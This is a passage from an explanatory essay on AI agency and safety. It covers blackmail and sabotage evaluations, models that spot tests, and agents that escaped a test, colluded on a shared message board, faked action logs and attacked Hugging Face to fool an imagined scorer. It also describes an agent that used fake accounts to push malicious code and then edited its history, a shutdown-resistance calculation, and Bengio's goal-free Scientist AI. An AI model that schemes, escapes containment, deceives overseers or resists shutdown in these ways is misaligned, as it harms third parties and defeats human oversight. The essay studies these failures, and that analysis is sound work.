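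Those 48 attempts covered 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompting method, with three attempts at each. A model that blackmailed half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of not doing so in any of three attempts. Some answers in the blackmail tests also hit the length limit before finishing, though they seemed to be heading for a refusal. The paper recommends harder and less public scenarios.

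Lynch and colleagues built simulated jobs to test 14 newer models from six developers for failures other than blackmail. In one scenario, a model worked on an AI research project that it had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change in one run, and the other ten models tested in this scenario hid nothing in 200 runs. Several of those ten interfered openly, which is easier to correct but still overrides the people in charge.

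Another scenario involved a company founder hiding a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The models that helped the founder didn't need a goal of their own because he gave them one. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a fully compliant model is a much smaller worry than one inclined to scheme, because people can tell it what to do. But compliance does little to protect investors when the person giving the orders is deceiving them.

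OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped the founder in some runs of this scenario and in others warned his investors, against his wishes. It is hard to see one settled aim behind both behaviors. They look more like different roles that the same opening allows, as in the game of twenty questions. Ordinary randomness in the details of each run may also have contributed.

All these figures come from scenarios that the researchers kept adjusting until something went wrong, often with particular models in mind. They show that the failures can occur, but they can't be used to rank the models. Even seeing no misbehavior in 20 runs proves little, since a model that misbehaves 10% of the time has a 12% chance of that result.

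### A threat sent in character

None of the three explanations makes a threat harmless. A real executive who received the e-mail about his affair would still have to decide before five o'clock whether to give in, even if he knew the sender was only playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues make the same point about a person who is deceived by a chatbot into sending real money to a real account. They warn that an AI system playing a character with an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a person under severe threat.

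The comparison with an actor is misleading on this point, because a theatre makes sure that a stage gangster's gun is a prop. An AI agent with a working e-mail account can do real harm even if it is only playing a role.

Something close to the blackmail scenario has since happened outside a test. An AI agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, and a volunteer who maintains the library rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision, according to Lynch and colleagues. The attack was public whether the agent was scheming, playing an aggrieved programmer or copying how people behave in online quarrels.

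The choice of explanation still matters for judging how dangerous a system is, because each one leads to a different forecast.

### Where the explanations disagree

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to negotiate the price of paper. In its files, the agent finds evidence that the supplier's sales manager has been falsifying his expense claims. Nobody plans to replace the agent, and the job doesn't resemble the plot of a film.

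If the agent is a schemer with a goal of its own, it has little reason to risk exposure over the price of paper. It will probably negotiate honestly and become dangerous later, when its own goal is at stake and it expects not to be caught. If it is playing a part, it will probably play a competent buyer, and the danger will come from a user or a dramatic series of e-mails that makes the job resemble a thriller. But if it is following a pattern in human bargaining, the compromising file may by itself make a threat more likely, however dull the job is.

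The right precautions also depend on why the agent resorts to blackmail. If it is scheming, the company needs monitoring that the agent cannot detect or predict. If it is playing a part, training that strengthens the assistant's character should help most. If the problem comes from its bargaining position, it would be better to keep the file out of the agent's reach and let it ask a manager for help when negotiations stall.

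Each explanation may be partly right. Human history may supply the pattern, stories may supply the character, and the character may then pursue an aim with some consistency. The role-play explanation currently has the best experimental support for the 2025 blackmail, because changing the stories changed the behaviour. The grading experiment suggests that the resulting character can have fairly stable aims.

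### Two models with the same test record

The difficulty is greatest when a model passes every test. For example, two hypothetical models each go through 1,000 blackmail scenarios without sending a threat. The first would never send one. The second behaves well only because it recognises every scenario as a test, and it would send a threat in half of real situations of the same kind.

The two test records are identical, so no analysis of the results can separate them. Suppose the developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its model is the test-spotter. Let p be this starting chance, and let c be the chance that a test-spotter gets through all the tests without a threat. After a clean record, the chance that the model is a test-spotter is

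pc / (pc + 1 − p)

When the model recognises every test, c is 1 and the formula gives p. The chance that the developer has a test-spotter stays at 10%, even after a million more tests of the same kind.

Testing does help if the model sometimes takes a test for real. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and sends a threat in half of those it misses. Then

c = (1 − 0.5(1 − r))¹⁰⁰⁰

| Share of tests it recognises | Chance of a clean record | Chance that the model is a test-spotter after a clean record |
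|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 99.9% | 61% | 6.3% |
| 99.99% | 95% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

A thousand clean tests are therefore strong evidence that a model is safe if it recognises 99% of them as tests, but almost no evidence if it recognises 99.99%. The developer can't tell from the score which rate applies.

The two models behave differently only in use. If real customers put each model in such a position 200 times a year, the harmless model sends no threats and the test-spotter sends about 100. Someone who knew why each model passed would have predicted this, but someone who judged them only by their test outputs would have rated them equally safe.

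A model that detects it is being tested doesn't need a mind to behave differently, just as Volkswagen's diesel software didn't. The model might simply have learned that the AI in a story about a safety test usually behaves well.

### Clean records in practice

Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both pass the blackmail test, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much more often in situations far from those it trained on. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Opus 4.5 had no such training. Sonnet 4.5 may simply have learned the right answer to one kind of question, without recognising tests at all. Haiku 4.5, the first Claude model to score zero, had the same training as Sonnet 4.5, so its score is weak evidence that it would behave well elsewhere.

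Training worked better when it used conversations in which a person asks for advice about their own ethical problem and the AI explains what it would recommend and why. These conversations look nothing like the blackmail test, but it took 28 times as much training on test-like scenarios to reduce harmful behaviour in the tests by about the same amount. The model trained on the advice conversations also did better on a broader assessment. A good score is stronger evidence when the developer has not trained the model on anything resembling the test.

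Another approach is to look for signs that the model suspects a test. In the research project scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would have hidden its interference less often in the first group, not more. But the difference is small, and the two rates would be equal if the model had hidden its interference in 6 of the 12 runs instead of 7. A model might also recognise a test without writing that it had.

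The same uncertainty arose in October 2026 over a more serious incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that AISI ran in July, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Mythos 5 mistook an unrelated developer's software project for part of the exercise, submitted malicious code to it, and used a fake account to vouch for the code. When a reviewer found the problem, the model called this an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. The developer never accepted the code, and AISI found no damage.

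AISI and Anthropic each investigated, and both found that newer models behaved this way far less often. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed. AISI said it could not rule out that the newer models were being careful because they recognised the test. These two explanations match the harmless model and the test-spotter described earlier, and the two organisations could not determine which they had, even with access to the models. AISI has since cut off internet access in this type of test, which protects outsiders but makes the test less like real use.

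## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the blackmail experiments, this attack had a real victim. OpenAI had not asked for the attack and took nine days to find out that its agents were responsible. Commentators have argued about whether the agents "went rogue". Most of those who object to the phrase deny that the agents had goals of their own, but still consider them dangerous.

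Most of the facts come from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one. For the other, METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on the records of about 1,300 agent runs and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

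### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a target program and identifies one weakness in it. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

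About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers.

Many of the tasks had no solution of the permitted kind. ExploitGym's developers put the share at 30% to 40%, while OpenAI counted 198 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved in its own tests. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, but they seem to have driven what followed, since they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

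(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for help by leaving a note in a service that the agents shared for installing software. Others replied, and over the next five days about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board. Some left their test environment and reached the internet.

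About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and gained access to some internal data. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the message board, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active there as the attack began quickly joined it.

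### A check that did not exist

By then the agents could already produce the right flag for any task, because they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags within hours of setting up the board. They did not submit them because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine the record of their actions, see that they had not used the named weakness, and fail them. OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags.

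The agents instead spent days trying to fool the imagined scorer. Some tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contain faked results, though all the fakes the investigators found were small trials. Other agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked.

The two reports disagree about what the agents were mainly looking for. OpenAI says they were trying to find solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think information about the scorer mattered more. Of 100 agents they examined that joined during the busiest hour, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the agents and the investigators did not check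 its classifications in detail.

This disagreement affects what would have prevented the attack. If the agents wanted solutions, keeping them offline would have helped. If they wanted to get past a scorer, one sentence in their instructions explaining how OpenAI would mark the test might have kept them from attacking Hugging Face, although it would also have encouraged them to submit the flags they had worked out.

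In either case, the agents acted to bring about a result, so they had intent at least in the as-if sense. There is no sign of malice by the agents or by OpenAI. A Hugging Face employee who helped to reconstruct the intrusion told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

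### The agents that held back

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that attacking external systems was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that refused outright, concluding that another agent was doing something malicious and that it should stay away. A second agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, and decided not to do either because of the ethical risk. But it kept using login details it had no right to.

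In a third case, an agent asked the others whether it could e-mail a researcher to request access to a dataset. One of them vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. That agent was apparently the same one that had found working Hugging Face logins and shared them with the others.

No agent is known to have tried to alert a human. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided it was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one.

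### The warnings OpenAI missed

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. It knew that an AI system was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were now attacking its own systems. OpenAI first found evidence that its agents might be the attackers the next day.

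OpenAI had seen earlier signs. Agents in training began leaving one another notes in May, and one of its teams noticed around the end of that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run. The staff on call found that agents were using the shared software service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken control of it. The company repaired the weakness they had used and wiped their messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and new agents had another message board running the next day.

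### Obedience or rebellion

An essay in Social Europe makes the most careful case that the agents did not go rogue. It uses "agency" in the thick sense, and tests for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The essay argues that the agents failed this test and were obeying rather than rebelling, because they kept working on absurd assignments. On this view, real agents would have questioned the assignments or broken out to be free.

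Calling the agents' behaviour "obedience" is only half right, because they kept the aim of a passing score but ignored the rules that came with it. If a pupil is told to pass an exam without help and breaks into the school office to steal the mark scheme, the pupil is still trying to pass but is hardly being obedient. In a blog post about the incident, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Its technical report treats the behaviour as reward hacking.

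The essay also claims that the agents acted for the "sole purpose" of completing their assigned tasks, but some gave up their own chances to help the others, and so were no longer serving the goal OpenAI gave them. One agent with a large remaining budget considered ending its run early so that the others could learn from the result, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

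The author replies that OpenAI had trained these models to coordinate, and that "sacrifice" is just human-sounding language they learned to use. This probably explains where the habit came from, and it does not require the models to have loyalty or courage. But it means that training produced an aim nobody assigned for this test, much as Häggström's chess program acquired a preference about rooks that no programmer wrote into it.

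The refusals are a bigger problem for the essay's test. Its author dismisses them as statistical variation because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. But if every refusal counts as chance, no system of this kind could pass. A fairer test would restart many copies of an agent from the same point and change one detail, such as how much damage the next step would do. If refusals became more common as the damage increased, chance alone would not explain them, but a trained habit still could. Wijk and colleagues could not try this with the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

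The essay warns of "potentially catastrophic consequences" and compares the agents to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which it calls an extremely dangerous instrument that people cannot handle safely. The author denies that the agents have agency in the thick sense, but is at least as worried as many people who think they do.

### Whether "rogue" lets the company off

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to the word "rogue" mainly because a story about conspiring machines makes it easy to forget that OpenAI tested its agents without proper safeguards and failed to act on warnings. "The danger is real, but the failures were human," she writes. She points out that someone could describe a virus just as dramatically, since an infection is also complex and involves coordination.

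The decision in June to let the test run continue supports Olson, but even critics of human-sounding language find it hard to avoid. Olson writes that the agents "deceived their human overseers". Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about how to escape human notice, and most of the attempted deception targeted an automated scorer. The clearest exceptions targeted Hugging Face, such as a malicious code change with a harmless-looking title. Olson admits that she too needs to be more careful.

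In *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, a Columbia Journalism Review column, Anika Collier Navaroli gives journalists similar advice. She describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on a previous holiday that the password was a surname and room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. Navaroli credits pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation". The comparison is a good argument against dramatic vocabulary, but it does little to show that AI systems lack agency, because a child who wants to play a game has goals. She also cites Associated Press guidance that reporters should explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

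This advice is sensible, and a report can follow it while still describing the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's failures were serious partly because its agents could search for a way out, so playing down what they did also plays down what the company failed to prepare for. "Rogue" can still be a convenient word. Modal, a cloud computing company, rented out a computing environment that the agents used during the attack. In a statement quoted by Willison, its technology chief correctly said that a customer had left this environment open to anyone and that "the rogue agent" had used it, neither of which was Modal's fault.

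Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), by Glyn Moody, combines the two concerns. Moody calls "rogue" unhelpful clickbait, then describes several incidents that worry him. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to help one another with tasks. They made some edits from an account whose name matched an administrator's except for one Cyrillic letter. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

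A column in Mint by a partner at the law firm Trilegal makes a different objection, that human terms lead to bad predictions. He argues that people who expect human motives will miss what drives these systems and choose the wrong safety measures. He says the agents were just finding "the shortest path" to passing their evaluation. But the shortest path was to submit the flags they already had. They took a far longer one because they had a false belief about the scorer, and it is hard to explain that choice without attributing a belief to them, at least in the as-if sense. Human terms can lead to bad predictions, as he warns, but so can mechanical descriptions.

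### A critic who doubts the danger

The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, comes closest to denying the danger as well. Writing in late October, he describes the reaction to the attack as "hysteria" and accuses commentators of repeating the AI industry's advertising. He says that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, and that they coordinated as instructed and followed a logical path to an outside server.

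Higgins's suspicion of OpenAI's motives is reasonable. An OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the incident was a "watershed moment for computer security", and a company that sells AI can benefit from a reputation for making powerful models. Higgins is also right about the limits of the outside investigation. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, excluded the quality of its own safeguards, and could remove non-public information from the report.

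He is wrong, however, that the agents coordinated because they were told to. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, but it meant these agents to work alone. The basic facts don't depend on OpenAI's word, because Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the break-in to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible.

Higgins concludes that either OpenAI had permitted the agents to reach Hugging Face or its restrictions were badly built. The restrictions were in fact badly built, which explains why the attack succeeded but does not make the agents any less hazardous. Publishing the excluded evidence about safeguards might make OpenAI look worse, but it would not show that the agents are harmless behind a weak barrier.

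### Agent "civilisations"

Much of this criticism is aimed at Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who wrote a post about the incident titled "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations". According to Olson, he speculated about the agents' frustration, called their shutdown a form of death and compared two of the coordinating agents to Philip II of Macedon and Alexander the Great. When readers complained that this made the agents sound human, he replied that their behaviour was hard to understand without words like "intention" and "collaboration".

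Within days, the agents had developed private mailboxes, ways to share large files, and rules for putting a job on hold or vetoing it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left by the earlier ones and used it to regain control of the software service.

Describing agents as if they were people is useful when it helps to predict something, and only some of Patel's words meet that standard. "Collaboration" correctly implies that stopping one agent won't stop the work. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget, and the newcomer carried on. "Brave", which Patel also used, adds no such prediction. An agent that ends its run because it expects to fail anyway will behave the same whether or not it has courage.

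Another reason to be careful with stories about the agents' society is that they rely partly on AI summaries. The investigators had too much material to read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise it. They warn that these copies may have been too charitable to the agents and exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated they were.

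### The comparison with the Morris worm

The technology writer Azeem Azhar takes a third position, summed up in the title of his article, "AI doesn't need a mind to run amok". He compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, one of the first programs to spread widely across the internet.

Robert Morris, a graduate student, wrote the worm to copy itself from one computer to the next. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but administrators could have stopped it by faking that signal, so Morris made it copy itself anyway about one time in seven. That rate was far too high. If the worm reached an infected machine 70 more times, it would leave about ten extra copies, all competing for the same processor. Thousands of computers slowed down or stopped working. Morris does not seem to have intended this, and the worm was a program with no intent of its own.

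The comparison with the Morris worm avoids Patel's drama, and it doesn't suggest that a system needs a mind to run amok. But it understates what was new in 2026. Morris designed his worm to break into computers, and the problem was mainly that it multiplied too fast. OpenAI's agents came up with breaking into Hugging Face themselves, without being designed to do it. The worm also had only the few methods Morris had given it, so it could not respond when administrators blocked them, whereas OpenAI's agents found other weaknesses when the company repaired its software service in early July.

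### What the ability to adapt added

OpenAI's agents did damage by trying one thing after another, whereas Knight Capital lost a fortune because its program could not adapt and kept repeating one mistake. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task. They were more likely to join the message board if they had more time to reason, and harder tasks could also make this more likely.

Training had encouraged this persistence. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, took control of the computer and changed the time directly. Training rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model that led the attack.

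The agents could also divide the work. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. Other agents recruited those that were nearly out of budget to carry out experiments likely to end their runs. An agent working alone learns nothing from an experiment that ends its run, because it has stopped before the result arrives, but agents still running could use the result through the message board.

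Sharing discoveries also makes it harder to reduce the risk by improving each agent. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in its products cut an agent's tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. Suppose that 1,200 agents each have a 1% chance of finding a way into a company, and that whichever succeeds tells the rest. The chance that at least one gets in is

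1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰

which is over 99.99%. If each agent's chance falls to 0.01%, the group's chance is 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰, or about 11%. Each agent is a hundred times safer, but the group is only about nine times safer. This assumes that the agents search independently, and the gain would be larger if they could not communicate.

The agents were not especially good at working together. They invented false theories about why their computers kept resetting. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then treated their silence as consent. They never found a general way to fool the scorer. Most of the important coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down. The agents' biggest mistake was believing in a check that did not exist. A program that could not adapt would have failed the task and stopped, but these agents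 could act on a false belief for days and harm another company in the process.

### The British tests

The attack was not an isolated case. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The total does not show how common such behaviour is, because it does not include the agents that behaved properly.

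AISI reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 122 of its test runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI, as quoted by Techdirt, says the agent also researched the project's maintainers and sent some real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. After someone challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look innocent.

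OpenAI's agents worked in large numbers and seldom tried to deceive people directly. The agent in the AISI case repeatedly tried to deceive people directly, and did not need other agents to do it. Its ability to get around obstacles also exposed it, since AISI's first security alert came when the agent tried to bypass a restriction on its network access.

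## Bengio's proposal to build AI without agency

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face because they kept looking for ways around whatever stopped them. The year before, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had argued that the pursuit of goals is the main source of danger in advanced AI and that developers should build systems that don't pursue goals. Searle also thought a machine needs motives to be a threat, but he found this reassuring because he believed computers could have none. Bengio thinks ordinary training can give them goals by accident. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he compares training to raising an animal, whose behaviour the owner can influence but not fully control.

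In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design an AI with no goals of its own. He calls the design Scientist AI. If he is right about agency, it should avoid the worst risks of today's agents even if it has as much knowledge as they do.

### Three parts of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but paralysed, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

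Goal-directedness is the hardest of these to define, because all training has an objective. A program that estimates from X-rays whether a bone is broken has no goal in Bengio's sense if its estimates depend only on the evidence. If its makers count a missed fracture as twice as bad as a false alarm, it will lean towards reporting fractures, so it has a preference. That preference may be sensible, but it comes from the makers rather than the evidence.

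This is close to agency in the thin sense, while affordances are mostly a matter of deployment.

Bengio and his co-authors claim that an AI system needs all three to cause a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop it, so removing any one would prevent most risks of this kind. *The Scientist AI*, a later LawZero overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, says more cautiously that removing one part "substantially reduces the associated risks". The caution is justified because none of the three is easy to remove completely. A system that can only display text still has some affordances, since its readers may do what the text suggests.

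The claim also covers only loss of control. Knight Capital's software had very little intelligence and essentially no goals, but its connection to the stock market was enough for it to lose $460 million.

### Why goals make a capable system worse than a faulty tool

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a detailed case for this worry in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considers systems that need not be conscious but that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they have strategic awareness, which means they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

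His argument has six steps. He gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps hold:

1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
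5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are personal judgements. Bengio's proposal could lower the second one, because people would have less reason to build planners if an AI without goals could do most of the same work. Cutting it from 80% to 40% would halve the product.

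Planning matters because it leads to instrumental goals. Suppose an AI system runs a warehouse and aims only to send out as many parcels as possible. It sends 100 a day. There is a chance q that the staff will switch it off at noon, which would cost it 50 parcels. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to send

100 − 50q

parcels. If it can disable the switch in the time it takes to send two parcels, it can expect to send 98. It therefore sends more parcels by disabling the switch whenever q is above 4%. A more capable system might disable the switch in the time it takes to send a tenth of a parcel, and would then do better by disabling it whenever q is above 0.2%.

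The calculation would be the same if the system were planting trees or treating patients, which is why Bengio and Carlsmith expect systems with very different goals to resist being switched off. A conveyor belt with a broken sensor can also ruin a day's parcels, but it does not become harder to switch off when engineers make it faster. Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

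A planner also has reason to hide its aims while people can still stop it. Its good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence that it is safe, as with the model that recognises every blackmail scenario as a test.

The warehouse example assumes that the system compares outcomes in this way and gives no weight to what the staff want. Today's models only partly fit this description, since they usually complied in the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues. The argument is more convincing as a warning about what more capable planners might do than as a description of current models.

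### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio thinks AI systems pick up unwanted goals in two ways. They learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then developers reward them for answers that people like. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people amounts to training it to "care" about the consequences of what it says. Scientist AI is meant to avoid both sources of unwanted goals.

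The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The world model weighs theories by Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory ∝ how well it predicts the data × 2^(−length in bits)

The second factor favours simple theories. A theory that takes 10 more bits to write down than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight, so it must assign the data about a thousand times the probability to end up with equal weight.

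The inference machine then averages over the theories instead of picking the best one. Suppose a company asks whether a new pesticide will poison a river. One theory has 60% of the weight and puts the chance at 1%. Another has 40% and puts it at 30%. The answer is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30% = 12.6%

A system that relied only on the leading theory would have reported a 1% risk. If the company accepts no risk above 5%, the difference determines whether it uses the pesticide.

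LawZero wants to keep its system from learning goals by imitation by labeling the training data by source, which it calls contextualization. The system would learn "this website claims that the Earth is flat" rather than "the Earth is flat". A thousand such websites would teach it more about people who believe in a flat Earth without leading it to adopt their belief. Similarly, it would treat a story about a computer that fights to stay switched on as evidence about what novelists write, not as an example to follow. If the role-play explanation of the blackmail experiments is right, contextualization would remove one cause of the blackmail.

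To keep the system from learning goals from rewards, its training must never depend on what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero calls this consequence invariance. The system may predict the effects of its answers, but training can't favour it for bringing about one effect rather than another.

Building AI without agency is difficult because some predictions affect whether they come true. Suppose a well-known AI system publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes a figure below 10%, customers stay calm and the true chance is 2%. If it publishes 10% or more, customers withdraw their money and the true chance is 95%. Both 2% and 95% would be accurate if published, so a system designed only to be accurate could publish either, and its choice would largely determine whether the bank failed.

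LawZero would address this by asking the predictor what would happen after each possible announcement, then letting a separate program that people can read and check choose between them. That program could follow an instruction to prefer the less harmful announcement. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

Bengio expects Scientist AI to help researchers form hypotheses and choose experiments. He also wants to use it as a guardrail that estimates the harm an AI agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

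### A safety argument for an unfinished system

In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the risk of a chosen harm above a set limit, even with a guardrail. They prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

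To define R, they take all the predictors that training could begin from and group them by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply this share within any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

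The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. The paper's example is a predictor that acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

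But assuming independence would also have made the senior tranches of mortgage securities look very safe before 2008. If 1 in 1,000 predictors has a blind spot that makes it underrate psychological harm in every conversation, then at least 1 in 1,000 will make all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and his co-authors say their figure is only an illustration and the theorem does not assume independence. They also say neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Tests could show that R is too large but could not, on their own, prove that it is small.

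They expect C to be small because training doesn't reward harmful consequences and so doesn't directly favor dangerous predictors. This is plausible but still a conjecture. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says the chance of a dangerous result is extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". The main open question is whether a real system would meet those conditions.

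The guardrail in this paper compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it gives none. It withholds the answer if the logarithm of the odds rises by a set amount, such as 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7, so the guardrail would block it. It would allow an answer that adds 0.1, but 50 such answers would multiply the odds of harm by about 148, turning a risk of 1 in 10,000 into about 1.5%. The paper notes this problem and suggests a risk budget for the whole system, but leaves the details to later work.

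Much of the system also remains to be built. The paper says what contextualization has to achieve but gives no finished method, and it lists testing among the next steps. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is evaluating the components one at a time and at increasing scale. The 2025 paper also proposed a version that would be quicker and easier to build, a guardrail made by further training an existing language model. Its guarantees would be weaker because the model would already have learned to imitate people.

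### Misuse by people with aims of their own

Even if Scientist AI works as planned, its users will have goals. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company described an experiment with their software, which normally proposed molecules for medicines and avoided toxic ones. They set it to search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, so the predictions remained untested.

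The software needed information about toxicity to avoid it, and the same information was used to seek toxicity out, without the software becoming malicious. Scientist AI would have this problem too, because a guardrail has to predict how an action could hurt people.

Bengio's 2025 paper warns that people could use Scientist AI to design weapons or write propaganda, and proposes using a second copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers. LawZero would also restrict members of the public to asking about facts, so they could not ask what an expert would do in their position. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio says that even a safe method needs strong governance because it could fall into the wrong hands.

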